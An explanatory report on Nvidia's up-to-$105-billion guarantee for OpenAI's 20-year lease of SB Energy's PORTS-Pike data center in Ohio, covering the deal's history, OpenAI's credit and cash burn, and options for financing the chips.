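# Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's lease of SoftBank's Ohio data center

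## What did Nvidia, OpenAI and SoftBank set out to do in Ohio?

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is a data-center site planned for a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, intends to build the campus and lease it for 20 years to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, will supply the computing equipment and has promised to cover part of the landlord's losses if OpenAI defaults. News reports in July 2026 put this guarantee at about $250 billion. The deal the companies signed on 17 August caps it at $105 billion and applies it to roughly the first half of the campus.

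### Owner, tenant and supplier

NVIDIA (2026) described each company's role in a joint announcement with SB Energy on the day of the signing. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and OpenAI will rent them. Nvidia will be the only provider of computing equipment on the site, so OpenAI cannot install a rival's chips there.

SB Energy owns the buildings but not all the land under them. The campus spans private and federal land, and SB Energy leases the federal part from the Department of Energy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia weighs $250 billion guarantee*. In a term sheet of 18 November, Pike County (2026) expects up to seventeen data-center buildings, built in phases.

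SB Energy, the landlord, started in 2019 as a renewable-energy developer and moved into AI infrastructure only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a data-center construction and operations firm, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing*. By the time of its latest prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, it had contracts for 8.8 gigawatts of data-center capacity, including 8.0 at PORTS-Pike. None of the 8.8 was operating yet, according to a summary by the investor-information service Quartr.

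Until now, OpenAI has bought most of its computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which run the data centers and sell it access to the machines. In Ohio, OpenAI would hold the lease itself. Tom's Hardware called the campus OpenAI's first as a tenant, but SB Energy's prospectus, as excerpted by Renaissance Capital, also lists OpenAI as the customer at a smaller campus in Milam County, Texas.

The companies have also invested in one another. In January 2026 OpenAI, the tenant, and SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy, the landlord, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy* (2026). Nvidia, the guarantor, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI by July, and in August it agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

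The federal government is providing land and helping to choose who gets the site's electricity. GovCon Wire's *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was involved in that decision, citing people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all spoken to Lutnick about the power in the weeks before the July report, so OpenAI was not the only company that wanted the site.

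### Leases and guarantees

The developer of a very large data center generally wants a tenant before building, because the building costs billions of dollars and has few other uses. Once the tenant has signed a lease, the developer can borrow against the promised rent. That rent repays the loan, so lenders have to judge whether the tenant will still be paying in ten or fifteen years.

The timing of payments at PORTS-Pike makes that question more pressing. OpenAI (2026) has said that it will start paying only as completed capacity becomes available, using money from its revenue and from investors. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032. SB Energy must therefore spend heavily before it receives any rent, and keep building for years afterward.

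A guarantee is a promise to pay a creditor or landlord if someone else does not. News reports also call it a backstop or credit support. For example, if a tenant owes $100 in rent and pays only $60, a company that has guaranteed the full rent owes the landlord the remaining $40. If the tenant pays in full, the guarantor pays nothing, but the promise is still useful to the landlord because lenders can consider the guarantor's finances as well as the tenant's. eWeek's *Nvidia Weighs $250 Billion OpenAI Backstop for Ohio Data Center* (2026) explained that under the July proposal, Nvidia's credit would back obligations connected to the project, so SB Energy could raise construction money more easily.

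Nvidia signed a residual value guaranty, a type of guarantee that covers the shortfall if the leased property is worth less than a set amount after the tenant fails. What Nvidia might owe therefore depends on the property's value and not only on missed rent.

Under the July proposal, OpenAI was to pay rent and SB Energy was to borrow for construction. The August announcement included a $1.5 billion Nvidia investment in SB Energy and a guarantee under which Nvidia might have to pay up to $105 billion. Press accounts have sometimes confused these kinds of financing. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) described the July proposal as the backing of a loan for OpenAI, and a photo caption in Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) called the August guarantee a "$105 billion investment".

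### The buildings and the machines inside them

Nvidia's guarantee covers land, power and shell, the industry's term for the site, its electricity supply and the buildings, without the chips or other computing equipment inside. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* lists these, along with advanced chips, memory and networking, among the resources an AI data center needs. SB Energy handles the work up to the racks, the frames that hold the servers, and its customers supply the servers and chips.

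This boundary matters because chips become outdated sooner than buildings. OpenAI will probably replace the chips several times during the 20-year lease. Nvidia plans to release a chip called Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027 and a successor line, Feynman, in 2028, so the first buildings may open with hardware that was not on sale when the parties signed. In the August announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the site as "long-lived infrastructure" for successive generations of equipment. The announcement included no price for the chips and no details of how OpenAI would pay for them.

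### Ten gigawatts or eight

Developers measure these campuses in gigawatts because the electricity supply limits how much computing a site can do. Floor area is a poor guide because each generation of equipment packs more processing into a rack, and a chip count would be out of date before the buildings opened. Energy Connects estimates that a gigawatt, or a billion watts, can run roughly 750,000 American homes at any given moment. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would supply about 7.5 million homes. Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Louisiana, is to have half the Ohio site's capacity, according to SiliconANGLE.

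Two figures circulate for the size of PORTS-Pike, 10 gigawatts and 8 gigawatts, and both are correct. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 10 gigawatts of new generation, which according to the August announcement "results in 8 IT-GW", meaning 8 gigawatts of power that reaches the computing equipment. Cooling and losses in wiring and transformers account for some of the difference, and a campus that generates its own power also needs spare capacity for when a turbine is out of service.

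Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a notice from SB Energy's lawyers, uses both measures, calling the site a "10 GW data center" and naming OpenAI as the customer for 8 IT-GW. Other documents mix them up. The county's fact sheet, quoted in Buckeye Country 105.5's *Public Benefits Being Negotiated from Piketon-Area Massive Data Center Development* (2026), says OpenAI is leasing "the majority" of 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, which suggests that another tenant might take the remaining two. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Route 23, Ohio* (2026), OpenAI's lease covers 8,024 megawatts, which is the whole planned computing load, so there is none left for another tenant.

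The signed guarantee covers 4.25 of the 8 gigawatts that OpenAI has leased. Both figures count IT power, the smaller measure. Nvidia holds an option on the other 3.75 gigawatts but has not committed to back them.

### The reports of June and July

In early June, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was considering leasing the Ohio campus. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026), the lease would run for 20 years, OpenAI would control the equipment, and payments would begin once the facility was operating, with a first phase in 2028. Nvidia was expected to supply the hardware and guarantee both OpenAI's lease and SB Energy's financing. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

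On Sunday, 26 July, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to provide about $250 billion in guarantees so that OpenAI could lease the 10-gigawatt project, according to Aaj News' *Nvidia weighs $250bn backing for OpenAI data centre project* (2026). The Journal cited people familiar with the matter. The whole project, including chips, would cost more than $500 billion. The guarantee would back the lease and the construction debt, while a separate arrangement, worth as much as $350 billion, would help OpenAI buy the chips. The Journal's sources said the deal would be OpenAI's first step toward controlling its own infrastructure and would secure demand for Nvidia's chips for years.

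Bloomberg also reported the talks, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Nvidia's shares were down 4.5% by late morning that Monday. The companies had not yet disclosed any terms, and Tom's Hardware cautioned that the arrangement could still collapse.

These accounts relied on unnamed sources, but the August announcements repeated most of what they described, including the 20-year lease, the 2028 start, rent that begins only when capacity is ready, and Nvidia's double role as supplier and guarantor. The joint announcement of 17 August mentioned "credit support" but gave no dollar amount for the guarantee. Reports published the same day did, such as Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* for Reuters. SB Energy's prospectus later gave the same ceiling, $105 billion on 4.25 gigawatts, as SiliconANGLE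 reported.

Although the deal has been signed, OpenAI said in its statement that development of the campus depends on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. Several of these were unsettled at the end of November.

### Timeline, March to December 2026

- **20 March:** SB Energy breaks ground at the site. Lutnick, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, attend. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) later describes the project as the world's largest AI data center.
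- **Early June:** The Information reports that OpenAI may lease the campus with Nvidia's backing.
- **26 July:** The Wall Street Journal reports talks on a guarantee of about $250 billion.
- **14 August:** The Journal reports that Nvidia has already cut the proposed guarantee.
- **17 August:** The companies announce the signed deal. OpenAI leases about 8 IT-GW, and Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion on the first 4.25.
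- **1 September:** SB Energy files publicly for a US stock-market listing. It discloses a net loss of $3.21 billion on revenue of $138.7 million for the first half of the year, according to Reuters' *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026).
- **22 October:** SB Energy is considering a delay of the listing to December or to 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.
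- **18 November:** Pike County's commissioners approve a non-binding term sheet on SB Energy's payments to local governments. No money will move until the two sides sign a definitive agreement, the county's lawyer tells the meeting, as reported by Salley (2026), in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*.
- **19 November:** SB Energy amends its listing documents to add third-quarter results. It has still not set a share price.
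- **24 November:** About 100 people fill a public meeting on the term sheet, and residents air complaints about the project.
- **29 November:** Cape Fear Advisors reports that satellite images from 27 October to 10 November show cleared land near the first two building sites and no foundations.
- **10 December:** Ohio's power siting board is due to hold a hearing on a 1.77-gigawatt gas plant at the site.

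## Why did OpenAI need Nvidia's credit to lease the campus?

SB Energy's lenders will depend on 20 years of rent from OpenAI, which has no credit rating from a major agency, spends more than twice what it takes in, and had less than $4 billion in revenue as recently as 2024. Nvidia's finances are far stronger, so its guarantee makes the loans easier to justify.

### How a tenant's credit sets the cost of a building

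After a lease is signed, the developer's banks lend in stages during construction, and interest builds up on each stage. Once the building opens, the rent covers the interest and pays down the loan, or the developer replaces the loan with long-term bonds repaid from the same rent. Rooprai and Bautzer reported that SB Energy's debt will probably include project-finance loans, whose lenders rely mainly on the project's income and assets for repayment.

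Those lenders study the tenant's credit because they have little else to rely on in Ohio. SB Energy is losing money and had no data center in operation as of its latest prospectus.

Lenders charge more interest when they think the tenant is more likely to default. Suppose a bank can earn 5% on a safe one-year loan and expects to recover half its money from a borrower that defaults. If it thinks one borrower in 200 will default during the year, it must charge about 5.3% to earn as much on average as it would on the safe loan. If it expects one in 25 to default, it must charge about 7.3%. Real lenders also charge extra in case their estimate is wrong, and the extra is larger when the borrower has a short history.

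Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's publish their own judgments of borrowers. S&P's lowest investment-grade rating is BBB-, and debt rated BB+ or below is called high-yield or junk. The rating affects how much a company can borrow and at what price. In *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, 鲍 reported for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that an investment-grade rating would let OpenAI sell bonds to insurers, banks and other institutions with conservative investment rules.

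A guarantee from a highly rated company can partly substitute for a credit rating. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* that Nvidia's balance sheet would in effect stand in for the rating OpenAI lacks, so lenders could price the debt on Nvidia's credit.

A recent chip financing for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, gives some idea of how much a guarantee lowers the interest rate. Broadcom, a chipmaker, guaranteed $42 billion of the $60 billion total, according to *Anthropic拿垃圾债评级，那OpenAI未来发债会是什么水平* (用钱之道, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese portal Sina. The other $18 billion had no guarantee and paid about 10%, a higher rate than the guaranteed part. The guarantee does not explain the whole gap, because holders of the $18 billion are also repaid after the other lenders.

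### OpenAI's finances at the end of 2026

OpenAI is a private company and does not publish regular accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from press reports based on investor documents or unnamed sources.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, revenue was $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

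OpenAI also told investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion in annualized revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Annualized revenue projects sales from a short recent period over a full year, so for a growing company it is higher than actual sales. The $50 billion was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

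The losses are also growing, though more slowly than revenue. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. It lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50. Some reports put the third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion because they include $2.6 billion of pay in company stock, which the adjusted figure leaves out, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

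Reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss differ more widely. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) put it at about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents, while TechSpot gave $21 billion. Spending of $34 billion minus revenue of $13 billion is about $21 billion, so the larger figure seems to include charges outside that spending.

A landlord's lenders care more about cash than about either measure of loss, because OpenAI must pay its rent in cash. The Information reported that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (relayed in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). OpenAI expects revenue to triple over the same period, from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

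In July, while the Ohio deal was under negotiation, OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would generate from 2026 through 2030, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, citing the Financial Times. If that total still holds, subtracting the $85 billion now expected for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030. The first Ohio rent is due in 2028. This calculation is rough because OpenAI has since raised its estimate for 2026.

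Computing is OpenAI's largest expense. In February, OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing, and by July it had raised that projection to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The July projection slightly exceeds the $840 billion in total revenue that OpenAI expected from 2026 to 2030. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) separately puts computing commitments through 2030 at $750 billion.

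Investors have covered the shortfall so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but 鲍 reported that the money could run out as early as 2028 at the pace of spending OpenAI expected in the summer. In September, OpenAI set out to raise another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. By early December it had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

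OpenAI's public statements are much less specific. When it announced the lease, it said it had based the size of the contract on its projected training needs and growing demand for its products. Given the cash forecast it showed investors in July, OpenAI will probably need outside money to pay the early rent.

### What weaker credit adds to the rent

Suppose a developer borrows $100 billion to build data centers for one tenant and repays the loan in equal yearly installments over a 20-year lease. The figures in this example are assumptions, not terms of the Ohio deal. Lenders charge 6% a year if the loan depends on a strong company's credit and 10% if it depends on a weaker company's, which is about the rate on the unguaranteed part of Anthropic's chip financing.

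| | Strong credit, 6% | Weaker credit, 10% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the first year | $6.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Yearly payment, interest and principal | $8.7 billion | $11.7 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Total paid over 20 years | $174 billion | $235 billion | $61 billion |

The developer has to recover these payments from the tenant. The higher rate makes the part of the rent that repays the loan about 35% larger, so OpenAI would bear the cost of its own weak credit even though SB Energy is the borrower.

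The delay before rent begins widens the gap. For every $10 billion the developer borrows two years before a building opens, it will owe $11.2 billion by opening day at 6% interest, or $12.1 billion at 10%.

Lenders also limit the size of the loan, usually by requiring the rent to exceed the loan payments by some margin so that a small problem does not cause a default. With a margin of 25%, a rent of $10 billion a year leaves $8 billion for payments. That supports a 20-year loan of about $92 billion at 6% but only $68 billion at 10%. At the higher rate, the owners would have to put in the other $24 billion.

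The saving in Ohio is probably smaller than the $3 billion a year in this example, because Nvidia has guaranteed only part of what OpenAI will owe. OpenAI expects $105 billion of revenue in 2027, so it might have chosen to pay the higher rate if that had been the only obstacle. The harder problem was probably finding lenders willing to lend tens of billions of dollars, at any reasonable rate, on the promise of an unrated tenant.

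### Nvidia's explanation and the lenders' doubts

NVIDIA says it stepped in because many frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most advanced models, have outgrown their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles". By its account, a lab may have plenty of customers but still lack the decades-long contracts and investment-grade financing that a site requires. Most of NVIDIA's customers, such as the large cloud companies, can secure sites by themselves.

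A simpler explanation is that lenders doubted OpenAI would be able to pay. This overlaps a good deal with Nvidia's explanation, since lenders use a credit profile to judge whether a borrower will pay. But if Nvidia is right, OpenAI mainly needs time to build up a record, whereas more years of accounts might not help if lenders doubt the business itself.

Anthropic's experience supports Nvidia's position. Anthropic had an operating loss of only $567 million in the third quarter, far less than OpenAI's, on revenue of about $17 billion. Fund managers still expect its debt to get a junk rating of BB, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). 用钱之道 attributed this to the company being less than six years old, not yet being profitable, and having committed about $900 billion to buy computing. This suggests that weak credit is common among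 young labs with enormous contracts.

Bankers for OpenAI and Anthropic argue that the labs' fast revenue growth, large cash reserves and strong demand already justify an investment-grade rating, according to 钛媒体's *投行争相游说国际评级机构，助力Anthropic与OpenAI争取“投资级”高信用评级*. The bankers have an interest in that conclusion because they hope to sell the labs' bonds.

There is also evidence of doubts about OpenAI in particular. On 12 July, just before that month's talks became public, S&P lowered the rating of Oracle, one of OpenAI's main cloud suppliers, from BBB to BBB- and named OpenAI as a key credit risk, according to 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion in contracts. S&P warned that if OpenAI got into trouble, Oracle would be left with data centers it could not fill. SB Energy faces the same danger in Ohio, with a much weaker balance sheet than Oracle's.

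Lenders also reportedly cut a loan to SoftBank, secured on its OpenAI shares, from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found OpenAI, which is unlisted, hard to value. This is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI can pay the rent, since a lender can be unsure what the shares would fetch in a forced sale and still expect the company to pay its bills.

In October, AIR Platforms, a start-up that uses AI to rate borrowers, rated Anthropic investment grade and OpenAI below investment grade, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026). AIR is not one of the major agencies, so its ratings probably matter little to bond buyers. But they do distinguish between the two labs, unlike Nvidia's general explanation.

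None of this comes from the lenders that SB Energy would approach, so their reasons have to be inferred. The plainer reading seems right, provided the doubt is about whether OpenAI can keep paying for the full length of the lease. A lender could expect OpenAI to pay comfortably in 2028 and still refuse to count on it in 2045. A tenant with a 3% chance of failing in any one year has about a 46% chance of failing at some point in 20 years, compared with about 4% for a tenant with a yearly chance of 0.2%. OpenAI's growth is good evidence about the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about the later years of the lease.

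### What else OpenAI could have done

OpenAI could have raised more money by selling shares, then either given SB Energy some of the cash as security against missed rent or built its own campus. Shares carry no interest and no repayment date, but selling new ones reduces existing owners' stake in the company. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, raising $100 billion would mean giving new investors 7% or 8% of OpenAI. OpenAI's difficulty raising even $20 billion in the autumn suggests that investors would have wanted a lower price. A stock-market listing might have reached more investors, but OpenAI has put that off until 2027.

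A cloud company could have signed the lease and sold the computing to OpenAI, which is how OpenAI gets most of its capacity now. The landlord's lenders would then have relied on the cloud company's credit. But OpenAI's computing bill would have had to cover the cloud company's borrowing costs and profit. OpenAI would also have given up control of the site, reportedly one of the lease's attractions.

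It is also unclear which cloud company would have agreed to take on the lease. Oracle had $168 billion of debt and another $260 billion in data-center lease obligations off its balance sheet, according to 鲍, and one more downgrade would make its bonds junk. Microsoft and Amazon are much stronger financially. S&P noted that they could use spare data centers for their own work if outside demand fell, which makes them safer tenants than Oracle. But Microsoft had itself been asking the Commerce Secretary about the Ohio site's power, and had less reason to take on the lease for OpenAI.

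A smaller lease would have required less credit. OpenAI might have leased only the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the planned computing load, and added more as its revenue grew. OpenAI expects that first phase to run largely on existing power infrastructure, so the phase could have gone ahead without most of the new power plants. But OpenAI would have given up its claim on the rest of the site, and Anthropic or Google, which had also inquired about the power, might have taken what was left.

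With a shorter lease, lenders would have had to trust OpenAI for fewer years, but the rent would have been higher. In the earlier example, repaying $100 billion over 10 years costs $13.6 billion a year at the strong company's 6% rate and $16.3 billion at the weaker company's 10% rate. Both are higher than the $11.7 billion a year for the weaker company over 20 years. The landlord could lower the rent by spreading repayment beyond the end of the lease, but its lenders would then have to rely on it finding another tenant.

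OpenAI could also have waited for a credit rating. In September, bankers were pressing for OpenAI and Anthropic to win investment-grade ratings quickly (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*). But waiting would have delayed capacity that OpenAI wants in 2028 and risked losing the site. A rating might also have saved OpenAI less money than the bankers hope. 鲍 reported that investors demanded more interest on SpaceX's bonds this summer than the company's rating implied.

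Nvidia's guarantee spared OpenAI these costs for the first 4.25 gigawatts. For the other 3.75 gigawatts, SB Energy's lenders will have only OpenAI's own promise unless Nvidia uses its option to extend its support or someone else provides a guarantee.

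## What were the $250 billion and the $350 billion for?

The $250 billion in the July reports was a guarantee on OpenAI's lease and on SB Energy's construction debt. The $350 billion was the upper limit of a separate plan to finance the chips that OpenAI would put inside the buildings. Nvidia and OpenAI were discussing both in July, but the deal they signed in August includes only the guarantee, at less than half its original size.

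*Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (The Straits Times, 2026), which carried Reuters' summary of the Wall Street Journal story, reported that Nvidia would reassure lenders by backing financing vehicles, which are companies that exist only to borrow for a project. Bloomberg's reporters had their own sources for the chip talks, according to *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026), so the $350 billion figure does not depend on the Journal alone, though both outlets may have spoken to the same people. Neither account explained whether Nvidia would lend the money itself, guarantee other people's loans or do something else.

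### A guarantee is not a payment

Like Fortune, other news outlets mistakenly described the guarantee as money Nvidia would spend. *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, began by saying that Nvidia had "agreed to spend" up to $105 billion. TechRadar made the same mistake about the July figure in one version of its headline for *OpenAI's giant Ohio AI project could exceed $500 billion in investments* (Udinmwen, 2026), which said that Nvidia "could invest $250bn".

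Nvidia pays nothing under the signed guarantee as long as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to relet the buildings at the same price and then try to sell them, and Nvidia owes only the remaining shortfall, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* (2026).

Suppose a company guarantees up to $100 billion of a landlord's losses. It thinks the tenant has a 20% chance of defaulting, and it expects the landlord would lose $30 billion in a default after finding a new tenant. The expected cost of the guarantee is 20% of $30 billion, or $6 billion. The company could still lose the full $100 billion if nobody wanted the buildings, so its investors and lenders have good reason to worry about that amount. But the company doesn't need $100 billion in cash when it signs.

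Chip financing does need cash, or something equivalent, from the start. If OpenAI takes delivery of $10 billion of equipment and pays for it over five years, someone has to go without that $10 billion in the meantime. It could be Nvidia, which would wait for its money, or an outside lender, which would pay Nvidia and collect from OpenAI.

### What the campus would cost

Nvidia's August figures can be used to check the $350 billion. According to Nvidia, each generation of equipment on the first 4.25 IT-GW would include about 1.5 million graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. That is about $35 billion to $47 billion per IT-GW, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU. The per-GPU figure presumably includes each chip's share of the networking and other equipment Nvidia sells with it.

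At the same rate, equipping all 8 IT-GW would cost between $280 billion and $375 billion. The July figure of $350 billion is toward the upper end of that range, so it was probably the cost of equipping the whole campus once.

Nvidia's equipment is only part of the cost of a data center. In *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center*, an analysis for the research firm Futurum, Burke (2026) estimated the rest by subtracting Nvidia's share from Jensen Huang's public figure of $50 billion to $60 billion for a complete gigawatt of AI data center. The table extends those estimates to the first part of the campus and to the whole campus.

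| | Per IT-GW | First 4.25 IT-GW | All 8 IT-GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia equipment, one generation | $35–47 billion | $150–200 billion | $280–375 billion |
| Land, power and shell (Burke's estimate) | $10–20 billion | $42–85 billion | $80–160 billion |
| Complete data center (Huang's figure) | $50–60 billion | $212–255 billion | $400–480 billion |

The estimate for land, power and shell is the weakest of these. Subtracting the equipment cost from the total leaves between $3 billion and $25 billion per gigawatt, depending on which estimates are used, so Burke's narrower range involves some judgment. The remainder would also include any computing equipment that OpenAI buys from other suppliers, such as storage. Still, the buildings clearly cost much less than the machines inside them, perhaps a quarter of the total.

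The Journal's total of more than $500 billion is higher than the $400 billion to $480 billion in the table. The difference may come from the two ways of measuring the campus. Multiplying Huang's figure by 10 gigawatts, the size in the July reports, gives $500 billion to $600 billion. The Journal's total may also include a $33 billion gas plant for the site, which Japan is funding separately under a trade deal with the United States, but the July reports did not make this clear.

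Neither total is likely to cover the replacement equipment OpenAI will need over a 20-year lease. The $350 billion would have paid for only the first set of equipment. If OpenAI replaced everything every five years at today's prices, it would buy four sets for the full campus, at a cost of $1.1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The actual cost could be far lower, because OpenAI might well keep older machines running longer or leave some halls as they are.

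### Why the sums do not add up to the project's cost

The $600 billion total of the $250 billion and $350 billion figures doesn't show that there was enough money for the $500 billion campus, mainly because the guarantee and the project cost measure different things. The July figures were also only rough limits, with chip financing of "up to" $350 billion and a project cost of "more than" $500 billion.

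The project cost is what the owners spend to build and equip the site. A guarantee on a lease can cover 20 years of rent, which has to repay the construction loans with interest. If land, power and shell cost $80 billion to $160 billion, as Burke's range implies, repaying it over 20 years at 6% interest would take $140 billion to $280 billion. The $250 billion guarantee is within that range but well above the cost of construction, so it may have been closer to the total rent over the lease than to the price of the buildings. The July accounts did not explain how the companies calculated it.

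The two parts of the July guarantee also overlap, because SB Energy would use the rent to repay the construction debt. If OpenAI missed $1 billion of rent and SB Energy then missed a $1 billion loan payment, a guarantor that paid the missing rent would cover both shortfalls with the same $1 billion.

The signed cap of $105 billion raises the same difficulty, because it works out to about $25 billion per IT-GW, more than Burke's estimate of the cost of land, power and shell. That makes sense if the guarantee covers more than construction costs, and NVIDIA says its support includes parts of the lease and power payments and a commitment on the site's residual value.

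It is better to compare the $500 billion with the combined cost of the chips and the buildings. The full $350 billion for chips plus Burke's range for the rest comes to $430 billion to $510 billion.

### Deferred payment, leases and special-purpose companies

A company that wants more chips than it can pay for has several options. They differ mainly in who pays Nvidia and who loses money if the company stops paying.

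The simplest arrangement is deferred payment, in which Nvidia delivers the equipment and OpenAI pays for it in installments, probably with interest. This needs no outside lender, but Nvidia carries all the risk and has to pay its own suppliers long before OpenAI has finished paying. The size of the Ohio order makes this hard. NVIDIA (2026) reported total assets of $320 billion as of 26 July, less than the $350 billion under discussion, and all its customers together owed it $63 billion. Nvidia would deliver the Ohio equipment over several years, so OpenAI could pay off some of the early machines before the last ones arrived. Even so, Nvidia would be lending OpenAI several times what all its customers together normally owe it.

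In a lease, another company buys the chips from Nvidia and rents them to the user. Nvidia gets its money on delivery, and the lessor takes the risk that the user will stop paying. On 4 December, SpaceX filed the terms of such a lease, for up to $51.3 billion of GPUs, with a lessor managed by the investment firm Apollo. According to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX pays 15% of the cost of each batch before the lessor buys it. The lessor finances the other 85%, which SpaceX repays in 19 equal quarterly installments over four years and nine months, at an average interest rate of about 8.28%.

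For a $10 billion batch, SpaceX would therefore pay $1.5 billion at the start. The lessor would put up the other $8.5 billion and get back about $447 million of it each quarter. If interest accrues on the unpaid balance, it would add roughly $176 million in the first quarter and less each quarter after that.

OpenAI would find such terms much harder to meet. On $350 billion of equipment, a first payment of 15% would be $52.5 billion. Repaying the rest over 19 quarters would take about $63 billion a year before interest if all the machines arrived together, though phased deliveries would spread out the payments. OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 is about $105 billion. A lessor would probably ask OpenAI for a larger first payment or a higher rate, because OpenAI has no rating from any of the three major rating agencies, while all three rate SpaceX investment grade.

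A lessor also has to get the money from somewhere, and for very large orders it may be a special-purpose company set up for the deal. Such a company could finance Ohio's chips as follows:

1. Investors set up the company and put in some of their own money.
2. The company borrows the rest, by selling bonds or taking private loans, and pledges the chips to its lenders as collateral.
3. It pays Nvidia for the chips and leases them to OpenAI.
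4. OpenAI's rent covers the interest and gradually repays the debt.
5. If OpenAI stops paying, the company leases the chips to someone else or sells them, and its investors usually lose their money before the lenders do.

The special-purpose company owes the debt, so its lenders normally cannot claim OpenAI's other assets unless OpenAI has guaranteed the loans. They depend on the lease and the chips for repayment. Nvidia could reassure them by promising to cover part of the loss if the chips are worth less than expected, much as it has done for the buildings in Ohio.

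Lenders look closely at the customer in these deals. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, borrowed at an effective rate of 7% on equipment that serves Meta, with the lenders relying mainly on Meta's contract. It pays 9% to 15% on the loans that it guarantees itself, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The highest rate is on a loan from 2023, when lenders had less experience with GPUs, so the customer does not account for the whole difference. But the comparison suggests that putting OpenAI's chips in a separate company would not by itself make the borrowing cheap, because the rent would still come from OpenAI.

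*Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), a note from the law firm BCLP, similarly distinguishes deals by what supports the debt. A project loan can work if customers have promised to pay for a fixed amount of capacity whether or not they use it. In other deals, lenders may depend on leases and the equipment's resale value, or on a company's own promise to pay.

Chip users can sometimes pay in advance instead. SemiAnalysis (2026), a chip industry research firm, found that some smaller cloud companies ask customers for up to the full value of a rental contract before it begins. The prepayment can cover the entire cost of the machines, so the cloud company needs no loan. In Ohio, though, OpenAI would buy the machines, so it would have to persuade its own customers to pay for computing years ahead or find the cash itself.

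### Why chip loans are shorter than building loans

A lender that takes a building as collateral can wait 20 years to be repaid because the building will probably still be useful at the end. Burke argues that lenders can judge the value of land, buildings and grid connections over as long as 30 years. But a GPU loses value whenever Nvidia chooses to release a much better one.

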